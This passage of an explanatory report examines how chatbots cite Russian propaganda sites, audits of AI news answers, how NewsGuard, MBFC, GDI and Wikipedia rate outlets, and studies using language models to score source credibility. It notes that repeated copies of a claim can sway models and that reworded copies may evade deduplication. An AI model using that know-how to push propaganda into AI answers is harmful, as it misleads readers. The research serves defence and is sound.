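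Maristany de las Casas also found few links to the Pravda network. He analysed 300 answers about the war in Ukraine from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% cited a source linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda. That share rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for those that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. A chatbot may have good reason to cite a state source, such as a Russian ministry for the Russian position, so a citation does not necessarily mean that it repeated a falsehood. But neither explanation covers the problem of chatbots finding more propaganda for people who already lean towards it.

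If the data-void explanation is right, using source ratings to block Pravda removes a bad source without adding a good one. The chatbot then has to say that it found nothing reliable, which chatbots have done much less often since they gained web search.

### Tests on more recent chatbots

NPR's July 2026 test had more encouraging results. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and the two organisations wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. They put these to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR scored the answers. The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that 12 of the 180 answers, or 7%, failed to challenge the narrative at all. Most of the remaining answers were muddled.

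NPR's lower figure doesn't show an improvement on NewsGuard's 35%, because NPR used no malicious prompts and counted muddled answers separately. The comparison with search engines is more useful. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, which happened in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%. One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made the chatbots look better. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them, and Bing's failed most of the time.

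According to Abu-Fadel, newer research on data voids by Morgan Wack, the first author of the DC Weekly study, and others found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. However, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models both before and after it had published articles about the claims.

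Pravda sites still appear among chatbots' sources. EU DisinfoLab summarises a German study from July 2026 of 675 queries to five AI systems, in which Claude referred to Pravda sites several times. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

### Errors in answers to ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited chatbots' answers to questions about the news in general, not just about Russian propaganda. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the second round. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)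 reports that 45% of the answers had a significant problem and 31% had problems with their sources.

These figures are not rates of falsehood, because an answer can be entirely true and still credit the wrong outlet. The BBC/EBU's companion toolkit lists sourcing errors such as unverifiable claims and misattributed syndicated reports. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they want regulators to act against AI companies. But wrong attribution is a serious problem for source rating, because readers can't use an outlet's score if the answer names the wrong outlet.

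According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews did not support about one in nine of the factual claims. Velora, which makes an AI research tool, tested its own product and its competitors' and found that all of them sometimes took a correct fact from a blog or content farm instead of the original source. This happened in 5% of research briefs from the best product and nearly half from the worst, according to EU DisinfoLab.

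Chatbots with web search also send people to different sites than search engines do. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran 55,936 queries through six AI search tools and two search engines, Google and Bing. Of the websites that came up, 37% appeared only in the AI tools' answers. This is partly because the study used more AI tools than search engines, but the overlap was below 40% even when the researchers compared one AI tool with one search engine on the same query.

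The AI tools cited fewer and less popular websites than the search engines did, averaging 4.3 links per answer against 10.3 per page of search results. This narrower selection was no more credible by the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that scores news outlets. Readers of a finished answer also depend more on the tool's selection, because they can't compare ten links and skip the dubious outlets as they could on a search page.

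### Whether models weigh sources themselves

Chatbots would have little need for outside ratings if language models could tell good sources from bad and wrote their answers accordingly. Two studies tested whether models do this by giving them invented facts, so that they could not rely on what they had learned in training.

For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitated a source, from Encyclopaedia Britannica and the New York Times down to Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction site and anonymous conspiracy texts, and carried a matching web address. In one example, the imitation encyclopaedia entry gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in a piece of fan fiction remembers it as $9.5 billion. The researchers instructed the models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

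The test has three tasks. In the first, the only document with an answer is unreliable, and the model should say that it doesn't know. Every model got this wrong more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the unreliable figure in nearly every case. The models did much better on the second task, in which a reliable source and an unreliable one disagree. In the third, the model writes a summary from one reliable and one unreliable source, and no model kept the unreliable source out entirely.

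The first task resembles a data void, and the second resembles a subject with proper coverage. The difference between them fits Alyukov and colleagues' finding that chatbots mostly go wrong where good sources are missing. But better search results would not solve the whole problem, because the models used the bad source even when explicitly told not to.

All the models could identify the better sources when the researchers asked them directly, but their written answers did not reflect those judgements. Models that reason step by step before answering did considerably better than the others, apparently because they first wrote down a judgement of each source. Larger models were not clearly better than smaller ones in the same family.

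Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as the colour of someone's shirt. The models generally did worse on this test, possibly because the articles looked alike. It matters more in practice than the fan fiction test, since propaganda sites imitate newspapers. But the models tested, such as GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are all well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. In NPR's test, ChatGPT pointed out without prompting that the figures for a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

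Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much the name of a source sways a model. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting statements about fictional people, places and organisations, and had 13 openly available models choose between them, first without sources and then with invented ones. The preference for a source is the change in probability:

preference = P(statement A, with sources) − P(statement A, without sources)

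If a model gives statement A a probability of 0.50 when neither statement has a source, and 0.65 when A comes from a newspaper and B from a social media user, its preference for the newspaper is 0.15. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, since models tend to favour an option because of its position.

The models ranked sources quite consistently, with government agencies first, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models put both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which source was more credible, the answers usually matched the models' choices, but clearly contradicted them in 38 of 195 comparisons.

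This ranking would be a poor substitute for a reliability score. The newspapers in the experiment had never published anything, and the models favoured them because their names combined a town with a word like "Herald". Fake local news sites choose such names to seem trustworthy. Ranking governments first makes sense for a birth register, but not for a war in which a government is spreading falsehoods. Gemini, for instance, cited a Russian foreign ministry report on "terrorist crimes" in answer to one of Maristany de las Casas's questions about Ukrainian refugees.

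The ranking is also easy to overturn. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a statement from a less credible source, the models could switch to preferring that source, even though the repetition added no evidence. The Pravda network repeats material in this way by copying it across many sites. The models tested were older and mostly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's chatbots. Additional training reduced the effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. A developer could also remove duplicates before the model reads the pages, but this would be harder if a propagandist had used a language model to reword each copy.

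## How human experts score a news source

A developer who wants to keep unreliable sites out of a chatbot's answers needs someone to decide which sites are unreliable. NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) have people do this for a wide range of outlets, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors do it for their own encyclopedia.

### One NewsGuard rating from start to finish

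A NewsGuard analyst, who is a trained journalist, reads the site and researches its ownership, income and practices. The analyst then judges the site on the nine criteria in NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. The last column of the table below is a rough guide to where the evidence for each criterion can be found.

| Criterion | Points | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes no significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 | Articles and outside facts |
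| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Articles and outside facts |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 | How the outlet is run |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | Articles |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Articles |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | How the outlet is run |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | How the outlet is run |
| Says who is in charge | 5 | How the outlet is run |
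| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 | How the outlet is run |

A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. NewsGuard concedes that this can make scores less precise, but says partial points are not feasible when people have to rate thousands of sites.

Suppose the analyst is rating an invented site, the Valley Courier, that has repeatedly published false claims about vaccines. It loses 22 points for false content. NewsGuard lists failing that criterion as a reason to fail the next one, so the Courier probably loses another 18, leaving it with 60. It also loses 12.5 points for publishing no corrections in the past year and 7.5 for not naming its owner, which brings its score to 40.

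The analyst drafts a report, called a Nutrition Label, with a verdict on each criterion and the evidence for it. NewsGuard tries to contact a site before publishing any failing mark, and the label includes any relevant comments from the site. The Courier's owner could also put his name on the site, which might raise the score to 47.5. Correcting the vaccine stories at this point would probably not earn the other 12.5 points, because NewsGuard can fail a site that corrects errors only as a result of its review. At least one senior editor and the firm's co-chief executives read the label before it is published. If the owner still disagrees, he can file a complaint, which NewsGuard publishes and links from the label.

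NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable and excludes them from its chatbot. A site whose only fault is publishing falsehoods could score exactly 60. The chatbot would still exclude it, because NewsGuard separately bars sites that promote provably false claims, but anyone who relies on the score alone would accept it.

NewsGuard gives more weight to accuracy than to accountability. A site that passes the first two criteria has to fail at least four others to drop below 60. Failing on corrections, opinion, headlines and ownership, for example, would leave it with 57.5. An anonymous site that fails only the four disclosure criteria at the bottom of the table gets 75 points and the label "Generally Credible".

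### Media Bias/Fact Check, GDI and Wikipedia

At MBFC, researchers, contractors and volunteers collect evidence, and the primary editor has the final say. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories. They give each outlet a political bias score from −10 (left) to +10 (right) and a factual reporting score from 0 (best) to 10 (worst):

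factual score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

In MBFC's example, an outlet with marks of 4, 6, 7 and 6 scores 5.45, which counts as "Mixed" on a scale where lower is better. Its score would fall to 3.85 if it had no failed fact checks, or to 3.70 if it were fully transparent about its owner, funding, authors, purpose and location. Either change would lift it to "Mostly Factual", though full transparency would improve its score slightly more.

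MBFC rarely checks facts itself and relies mainly on other fact-checkers. An outlet with no failed fact checks may therefore be accurate, or so small that nobody has checked it. MBFC also publishes a credibility rating that adds points for low bias, high traffic and ten years in existence. Popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, especially for partisan outlets, yet a new, strongly partisan outlet with a "High" factual rating gets 4 points (medium credibility) if it has few readers and 6 points (high credibility) if it has many.

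The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) is a non-profit organisation that rates news outlets, mainly for advertisers. For its *Disinformation Risk Assessment* (2022), a team at the University of Texas at Austin reviewed 69 American news sites. The team took 20 articles from each site, half from its most shared stories on Facebook and half on subjects likely to attract disinformation. They removed the names of the outlet and the author, and three analysts answered 17 questions about each article. Removing the names is a good safeguard against prejudice, but an analyst who also has to investigate the site's owner cannot work without knowing the outlet's name.

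The answers produced a Content score, in which bias and sensational language counted twice as much as accurate headlines. Analysts also produced an Operations score by answering 72 questions about how each outlet was run and seven more about documented breaches of its own rules. The final score was the average of the two, from 0 for the highest risk to 100 for the lowest. It did not estimate how often a site was wrong, because the articles were not a random sample and GDI did not try to establish whether a site carried disinformation.

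GDI's risk categories are relative, so advertisers who read "high risk" as an absolute warning are misreading it. The middle categories are each one standard deviation wide, here 11.43 points, and centre on the average score of about 63. If every site improved by ten points, the categories would also move up by ten points and no site would leave "high risk". If scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of sites fall into the two worst categories, however good the press is. In the American study, 23 of the 69 sites did.

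AllSides, which rates media bias, objected that the Global Disinformation Index (GDI) mixed bias with information quality and was harder on right-leaning outlets. GDI now puts more emphasis on tracing the money that harmful content earns, according to its *About Us* page.

Wikipedia's editors sort news sources into categories instead of giving them points. Volunteers debate whether an article may cite a particular outlet, and when the same outlet keeps coming up, they record the consensus in a list called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The list has five categories, from generally reliable to blacklisted. Context can override an outlet's category, and a single number for each outlet can't express such exceptions. According to the list, a good newspaper may be unreliable on a highly technical subject, and a very poor source may be acceptable for routine facts about itself.

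### What shows in an article and what does not

Raters can judge headlines, tone and bias from an article's text, but they have to look at how the outlet is run to assess ownership, funding and corrections. These organisational criteria make up half of GDI's score and 37.5 of NewsGuard's 100 points. Another 40 NewsGuard points depend on comparing articles with facts from elsewhere, which leaves 22.5 for criteria that raters can judge from the text alone.

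Editorial control belongs mostly with the organisational criteria. A reader can see that a bribery story quotes two witnesses, but not whether an editor insisted on the second. A content farm that rewords a careful news agency report also copies its calm tone and balance, but still has no editor who answers for mistakes. Both NewsGuard and MBFC now consider editorial control when they rate sites that publish AI-generated text. MBFC may class a site as "Questionable" if it routinely publishes such text without clear human review, and NewsGuard can fail a site if undisclosed AI text without adequate oversight leads to egregious errors.

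Organisational criteria can also mislead, because a site's published policies may not match its practice. GDI rated the *New York Post* high-risk largely because the paper published no guidelines on matters such as sources, fact-checking and corrections. GDI said it could not count any unpublished policies the paper might have. More than 60% of the American sites scored below 50 on Operations, and only NPR scored higher on Operations than on Content. In the Philippines, 28 of 35 sites scored below 40 on Operations, according to Rappler.

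NewsGuard's test for corrections is better because it looks for at least one published correction a year and does not require a policy. Anyone can generate a corrections policy with a language model in a minute, but building an honest record of corrections takes years.

Text criteria are easier to apply from a desk, but experts often disagree when applying them. Pratelli and colleagues had two of three trained annotators read each of about 350 Italian articles and allowed them to consult each other. On the 340 articles compared, the annotators gave different answers on headline accuracy for 108, on bias for 79 and on sensational language for 72. Most of these differences were one step on a four-step scale. The annotators also disagreed for 30 articles on the yes-or-no question of whether the article negatively targeted a person or group.

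### How far raters agree about outlets

Raters agree more about whole outlets, at least on how they rank. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings that together covered 11,520 websites. NewsGuard had rated 8,178 of them and MBFC 3,216. A team of academics had combined several existing lists covering 4,767 sites. Ad Fontes Media, where analysts with left, right and centre views rate each article, supplied 283 ratings, and eight professional fact-checkers had rated 60 sites. The sixth set was the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites.

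Rank correlations between pairs of sets of ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The Iffy index probably explains some of the weaker correlations, because the researchers gave every site not on it a perfect score. A site called What Does It Mean got 1 out of 1 this way, although the fact-checkers had given it 0 and MBFC 0.11.

Raters whose scores correlate highly can still disagree widely about individual outlets. On the same scale from 0 to 1, MBFC gave the progressive site Common Dreams 0.75 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.03. NewsGuard gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.92 and the fact-checkers gave it 0.58, so a researcher who applied NewsGuard's cutoff to the fact-checkers' ratings would classify a major newspaper as unreliable. That cutoff would exclude 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Much of this gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers'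 60 were hyperpartisan or published fake news.

### Combining the ratings into one score

Lin and colleagues reduced all these ratings to one score per site with principal component analysis. Imagine a chart with a dot for each outlet, placed by MBFC's rating on one axis and Ad Fontes' on the other. If the two raters mostly agree, the dots form a long, narrow cloud. The analysis finds the line along which the dots spread out most, and an outlet's position on that line is its combined score. With more than two sets of ratings, the score is a weighted sum:

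score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ

Each r is one of the outlet's ratings minus the average for that set of ratings, and each w is a weight. The method uses the weights that make the scores vary as much as possible, provided the squares of the weights add up to 1. Ratings that rise and fall with the others tend to get more weight, and a rater's individual quirks tend to cancel out.

The calculation needs a rating from every set for every site, and most were missing. The fact-checkers had rated only 0.5% of the sites and Ad Fontes 2.5%, so the researchers used a machine-learning model to predict each missing rating from the ones they had, a step called imputation. On the final scale, Reuters gets 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0.00. The published score leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because the firm does not allow others to publish aggregates that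 include them, but adding them changes little.

The combined score accounts for 68.21% of the variation in the completed ratings. This probably overstates how far the six raters agree, because the researchers produced several completed datasets and kept the one in which the ratings correlated most strongly. They also used 16 columns of ratings rather than six, and some columns were averages or minimums of others, so these would correlate anyway. In simulations the method recovered missing ratings fairly well, so the score is still useful, though for little-known sites it is largely a prediction.

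Some of the 16 columns measured political neutrality rather than accuracy, so an outlet with strong views can lose points even if its facts are right. This matters because automated systems learn from the score. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses it as the reference for predicting the credibility of websites.

### Why raters can agree and still be wrong

Lin and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the differences between outlets may be real. For the extremes this is convincing, since it is hard to think of a prejudice that would make Natural News look worse than Reuters if it were not. Agreement says less about outlets in the middle, because every rating can contain an error that all the raters share:

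rating = true reliability + shared error + the rater's own error

Combining many ratings reduces only the last term. If all six raters overestimate old newspapers by ten points, perhaps because they have not noticed how much of the text is now machine-generated, the combined score will be ten points too high and the raters will still agree with each other. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their score would carry over any bias that all their sources share.

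The six sets are not independent, so they are likely to share errors. The Iffy index takes its sites from those that MBFC rates low. MBFC relies on fact-checkers in the International Fact-Checking Network, and the eight fact-checkers came from the same network. If the network's members neglect a subject or a region, half of the sets may cover it poorly.

Fact-checking a random sample of stories from outlets with high, middling and low scores would directly test whether the scores track accuracy. A hundred stories from each of 50 outlets would take 5,000 fact checks, which would be expensive but only necessary occasionally.

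### Cost, delay and coverage

GDI's method requires three analysts to read each of 20 articles per site, for a total of 60 readings. Applying it to the roughly 17,000 English-language news sites that Burdisso and colleagues found would take about a million readings, plus the work of researching each outlet's ownership. NewsGuard and MBFC need less reading, but a few senior people have to approve all their ratings.

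Delay also makes ratings less consistent. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) introduced its current formula in January 2025 and applies it to new sources, and to old ones when it reviews them again. MBFC has 9,850 live sources, according to its *About This Data*, and until it has reviewed them all under the formula, two outlets with the same label may have been rated under different rules.

Raters start with the outlets that have the most readers. NewsGuard says on its page *Global Leader in Information Reliability* that it covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of engagement. That is nearly complete for people who choose their own news, but less adequate for chatbots, which can cite a site that hardly anybody visits. Wikipedia's list has the same gap, because editors add an outlet only after discussing it repeatedly.

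Coverage also tilts towards English. NewsGuard's *FAQ* lists nine countries of operation: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, France, Italy and Austria. According to NewsGuard's policy on AI, its analysts draft all their work in English, even about foreign sites. MBFC bases its left-right scale mainly on American politics. GDI has studied more than 20 countries, but in the United States it reviewed only English articles, although the sites in its sample published in English, Spanish or both. Such a review would now miss the non-English articles, in which Russell and colleagues found a much higher share of machine-written text.

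## Using language models to check articles against journalistic criteria

GDI's method requires 60 readings per site, which a language model can do quickly and cheaply. Researchers who automate the reading mostly follow the same procedure. They collect a sample of an outlet's articles and remove the outlet's name. They turn each criterion into a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the article negatively targets a person or group, and have the model answer it for every article. They then combine the answers into a score for the outlet.

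Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, review 175 papers and argue for assessing credibility in two stages, first the separate signals and then the overall score. Unlike a single verdict, this approach lets an editor see which criterion lowered the outlet's score and dispute it.

### Why researchers hide the outlet's name

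A model that knows who published an article may judge the publisher instead of the text. Liao and Cao (2026) tested this in *Brand-as-Memory* with images of newspaper pages that carried identical articles under different mastheads. They asked a small model that can read images whether each page came from a credible, trustworthy news source. The probability of a "yes" was above 99% under the *New York Times* masthead and about 1% under the *National Enquirer* masthead.

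The question was about the source, so the publication's name should make some difference, but it is worrying that a respected name outweighed obvious warning signs in the article. Telling a model to ignore the source may not be enough, since Liao and Cao cite a study of twelve models in which preferences for particular sources persisted despite such instructions. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar bias beyond news brands, in which models' agreement with a text changed with the nationality of its supposed author.

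Hiding the publisher's name also makes a test more informative. *The explanation makes sense* (2026) used a collection of 34,737 articles, about 97% of which had the same political label as their publisher. A model that recognised the publisher could label nearly all of them correctly without reading them.

### The Italian study

Pratelli and colleagues compared GPT-4o with three human annotators, criterion by criterion. They took 352 articles that 34 Italian news sites published between April and October 2021, about ten per site, and removed the names of the sites and authors. The annotators were two media and communication specialists from the researchers' department and a doctoral student in data science. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to answer as an experienced journalist.

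The questions covered five of GDI's criteria: whether the headline was accurate, whether the article opened with a summary of the facts, whether it negatively targeted anyone, how biased it was and how sensational its language was. A sixth question asked what type of article it was. The annotators and the model gave 6,081 answers. GPT-4o gave the same answer all three times it was asked each question, but the researchers had set it to give the most predictable output, so this consistency is not evidence that the answers were right.

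Cohen's kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.71 for negative targeting, 0.21 for bias and 0.17 for sensational language. Pratelli and colleagues treated 0.4 as the minimum acceptable agreement. The questions about the opening summary and the type of article also met this threshold, but the question about headline accuracy did not.

Even these figures overstate performance, because the researchers calculated kappa only for articles on which the two human annotators agreed. A rating service would also have to score the articles on which they disagreed, which for bias were 79 of 340 and presumably included many of the hardest.

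### Four possible answers or two

The annotators and the model each chose from four answers when rating bias and sensational language. For sensational language, the answers were "sensational", "quite sensational", "quite neutral" and "neutral". When Pratelli and colleagues merged the four answers into two, kappa rose from 0.21 to 0.48 for bias and from 0.17 to 0.55 for sensational language.

Merging the four options into two raises agreement because most disagreements were between adjacent options. The annotators called the language of 188 articles "neutral". GPT-4o gave the same answer for 82 of them, "quite neutral" for 96 and "quite sensational" for 10. Counting "neutral" and "quite neutral" as the same answer raises agreement on these articles from 82 to 178. Kappa rises less because agreement by chance is also more likely with two options.

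With only two options, the score no longer shows degrees. If all ten sampled articles from one outlet are "quite sensational" and all ten from another are "sensational", both outlets get the same mark. A rater would also miss the first outlet's shift from "quite sensational" towards "sensational". A weighted kappa would have kept this information while penalising the model's near misses less than its large errors.

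The researchers also merged the options after seeing where the model had gone wrong and measured the improvement on the same articles, so new articles would be a fairer test. On the scale that Pratelli and colleagues use to interpret kappa, 0.48 and 0.55 still count as weak agreement, and 0.71 as moderate.

GPT-4o erred mostly by marking articles as more sensational and more biased than the annotators did. That may be acceptable if a person reviews the articles it flags, but unreviewed scores would be too harsh on ordinary newspapers.

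### Disputes between experts and the missing criteria

Pratelli and colleagues also report that GPT-4o can help settle disagreements between human experts. They looked only at serious disagreements, in which the experts gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no question or were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale. People then re-examined the disputed articles to decide on the right answer.

| Criterion | Serious disagreements | Model right | Still undecided after review |
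|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Accurate headline | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sensational language | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Negative targeting | 30 | 18 | 12 |

The paper reports a 100% success rate for the model on bias, but this is based on four articles. For these, GPT-4o chose an answer between those of the two annotators, as a reviewer seeking a compromise would also do. The rate for negative targeting is also 100%, but this excludes the 12 articles on which the reviewers could not decide. This is too little evidence to let a model overrule an analyst.

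The study left out all the organisational criteria, which make up half of GDI's score, because the text of an article rarely contains the information needed to assess them. It also left out GDI's question of whether another reliable local outlet had covered the same event, which is the closest to a fact-check. An invented story with a fitting headline, a clear opening summary and a calm tone could therefore pass all five criteria.

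### Newer models and the wording of the question

Nobody appears to have repeated the Italian study with a current model. The closest study is *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026), in which 354 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated 300 English-language articles for bias on a six-point scale. The researchers gave every rater a written definition of bias and varied what the definition included.

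The ratings depended considerably on the definition. People gave the same articles an average rating of 3.77 when "linguistic bias" meant loaded choice of words and 2.97 when it meant demeaning labels. The models' averages shifted even more, by up to 1.13 points for Claude and 1.47 for GPT-4o. Longer explanations of the same definition made little difference. A rating service could therefore change many outlets' scores by rewriting one question, even if what they publish stays the same.

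All four models gave lower bias ratings than people did, averaging between 2.09 and 2.45, compared with 3.11 for people. This is the opposite of the Italian result, although both studies used GPT-4o. Adding a fixed number of points can't correct for a model's strictness, because that strictness depends on the question, the scale and the people the model is compared with.

Using a second model as a check would not help much either. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with Claude's at 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the type of bias, but the models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.26 to 0.51.

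The human annotators hardly agreed with one another, even when they used the same definition. Wessel and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters. It was 0.39 overall, 0.56 for political bias and 0.17 for linguistic bias. Experts also disagree, and *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) cites an alpha of 0.39 to 0.40 for experts who labelled single sentences. When people disagree this much, a low kappa between a model and a few annotators is weak evidence that the model is at fault.

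Some criteria are easier to judge than others. *Public Service Algorithm* (2025) had models score articles by public broadcasters' editorial values. It found that people agreed closely on which articles were analytical but often differed on which were forward-looking.

Better instructions may also help. For *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals developed detailed rules for judging chatbots' answers to political questions. When other experts applied the rules, their agreement on whether an answer was neutral reached an alpha of 0.72. An automated judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts' final verdicts with a macro F1 of 0.85.

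This result on neutrality is much better than GPT-4o's on bias in the Italian articles, which suggests that vague questions explain part of the earlier disagreement. But Wilde and colleagues graded chatbots' answers rather than newspaper articles, and their company, Forum AI, keeps the full rules secret, so a newspaper could hardly contest a bad mark.

### Combining the answers into a score

Pratelli and colleagues compared answers article by article and did not go on to rate the outlets. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, took that step. They collected 25,141 English-language articles from 300 sites, 100 each from those that MBFC rates as having low, medium and high credibility. Meta's Llama 3.3 made four checks on each article without knowing the site's name:

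- whether the article is factual, mixed or misleading, judged against what a Google search returns
- whether it uses propaganda techniques, such as appeals to fear
- whether its title is honest or deceptive
- whether it is politically biased or neutral

For each site, the program calculates the share of articles in each category and passes these shares to a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that lead to a rating. One question might be whether the factual share exceeds a certain level. The program sets the questions and cut-offs using MBFC's ratings of other sites. Anyone can read the finished tree, and Llama also writes a short justification for each check.

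The tree's rating matched MBFC's for 88% of sites. GPT-5.5, which rated each site directly from at most five articles, matched 59%. The tree had learned from examples how MBFC separates one rating from another, and GPT-5.5 had not, so these results do not show that Llama is better at judging sites.

The fact check helped the tree separate the categories more than any other input. On a standard measure of each input's contribution, the share of factual articles accounted for 57% and the share of articles free of propaganda for 29%. Political bias accounted for about 5%, deceptive titles for 2% and web page design for none.

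The score therefore depends mainly on a judgement that experts find difficult. In Wilde and colleagues' study, fact-checking specialists reached an alpha of only 0.39 on whether individual claims were true, mostly because they differed on how strictly to apply the standard. Three computer science postgraduates who reviewed 100 articles for Eldifrawi and colleagues agreed much better with each other and with Llama. But the researchers gave them the evidence to check each article against, so the comparison did not test whether a Google search finds the right evidence.

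The search creates two further problems. Llama is instructed to rate an article as factual only if it matches the evidence completely, which puts original reporting at a disadvantage. If only one local paper reports that the mayor took a bribe, Llama has no other report to match it against and may rate the article as misleading. A content farm's rewording of a news agency report avoids this problem because it matches the agency's report. Searching for an article's text can also return the article itself with the publisher's name, and Eldifrawi and colleagues do not mention removing such results.

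Llama's check for political bias looks weaker than its fact check. On an existing test with equal numbers of biased and neutral articles, it was right 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers classified the bias of whole sites correctly in 82% of cases using the bias check alone, and in 90% when they added the fact check results. They cite an article that called a claim by Donald Trump about unemployment "absolutely nonsense". Those words would be biased if the claim were true, but it was false. Bias therefore depends on facts as well as style, so a model that reads only the article may be unable to judge it.

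### Giving recent articles more weight

Outlets change, so Eldifrawi and colleagues give each article a weight that falls with its age:

weight = 1 / (latest year − article year + 1)

The latest year is the year of the site's most recent article in the sample. Suppose a site has 10 misleading articles from 2026 and 30 factual ones from 2024. Without weights, 25% of the articles (10 of 40) are misleading. With weights, each article from 2026 counts as 1 and each from 2024 as 1 / (2026 − 2024 + 1) = 1/3. The weights of the misleading articles and of the factual ones then both add up to 10, so the misleading share is 50%.

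Giving recent articles more weight could help with sites like those that Brown Brothers Media bought for their existing readers. If such a site had published 100 sound articles a year from 2022 to 2025 and 100 misleading ones in 2026, the share of misleading articles would be 20% without weights and 44% with them.

In a separate test that predicted MBFC's five levels of factual reporting, accuracy was 0.90 without time weights and 0.95 with them. However, the version without weights gave the tree the number of articles in each category, while the weighted version gave it shares. That change may explain some or all of the improvement, because ten misleading articles are a much stronger sign of unreliability on a site with 20 articles than on one with 1,000. A test with unweighted shares would have isolated the effect of the weights.

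The improvement was also small in absolute terms, from nine errors to four. One of the corrected sites was CBS Sports, with 16 factual articles out of 18. The weights raised its factual share only from 0.89 to 0.90, but that moved it from "mostly factual" to "high". A single article could change the category of a site that close to a cut-off.

Time weighting can make such accidents more likely when a site has few articles. The site act.tv had one article from 2025 and four from 2016. The recent article carried 71% of the weight, and Llama wrongly classified it as factual, which raised the site's rating from medium to high credibility.

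The formula is also crude because it counts age in whole years. An article from December 2025 gets half the weight of one from January 2026, while articles from January and December 2026 count the same. Because the formula measures age from the site's latest article, the 2020 articles of a site that stopped publishing that year still get full weight.

### The test on new sites

Time weighting has almost no effect on the scores of new sites, which most need automatic scoring, because every article on a site that opened this year has a weight of 1. Scoring these sites well depends on whether the four checks work without a past record.

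Eldifrawi and colleagues tested this on 60 sites, using only articles published after Llama 3.3's release in December 2024. Llama could not identify the source site when shown sample articles. The tree, trained on the other sites, matched MBFC's rating for 55 of the 60 (92%), and its five errors were all one level off. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. GPT-5.5 matched 56% of the ratings when it relied on information about the sites from its training.

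Only 30 of the 60 sites were new, and the others were established outlets with new articles. The paper gives no separate accuracy for the new sites, but even if all five errors were on new sites, the method would have rated 25 of the 30 correctly. This is the best evidence so far that reading articles can reduce the new-site problem. However, MBFC had already rated every one of these sites, so they may be more prominent than most of the content farms that NewsGuard counts.

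The number of articles also matters. In the main test, all the errors involved sites with fewer than eight articles. The data contained only one Fox News article, and because that article was neutral and factual, the tree gave Fox News a high rating, while MBFC rates it low. Eldifrawi and colleagues recommend using more than eight recent articles.

A content farm publishes eight articles in a day, so a rater would not have to wait long to collect them. But eight articles are too few to reliably catch a site that, like DC Weekly, mixes occasional falsehoods into ordinary news. If one article in 20 is false, a random sample of eight has a 66% chance of containing no false articles.

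### Asking about the outlet instead of its articles

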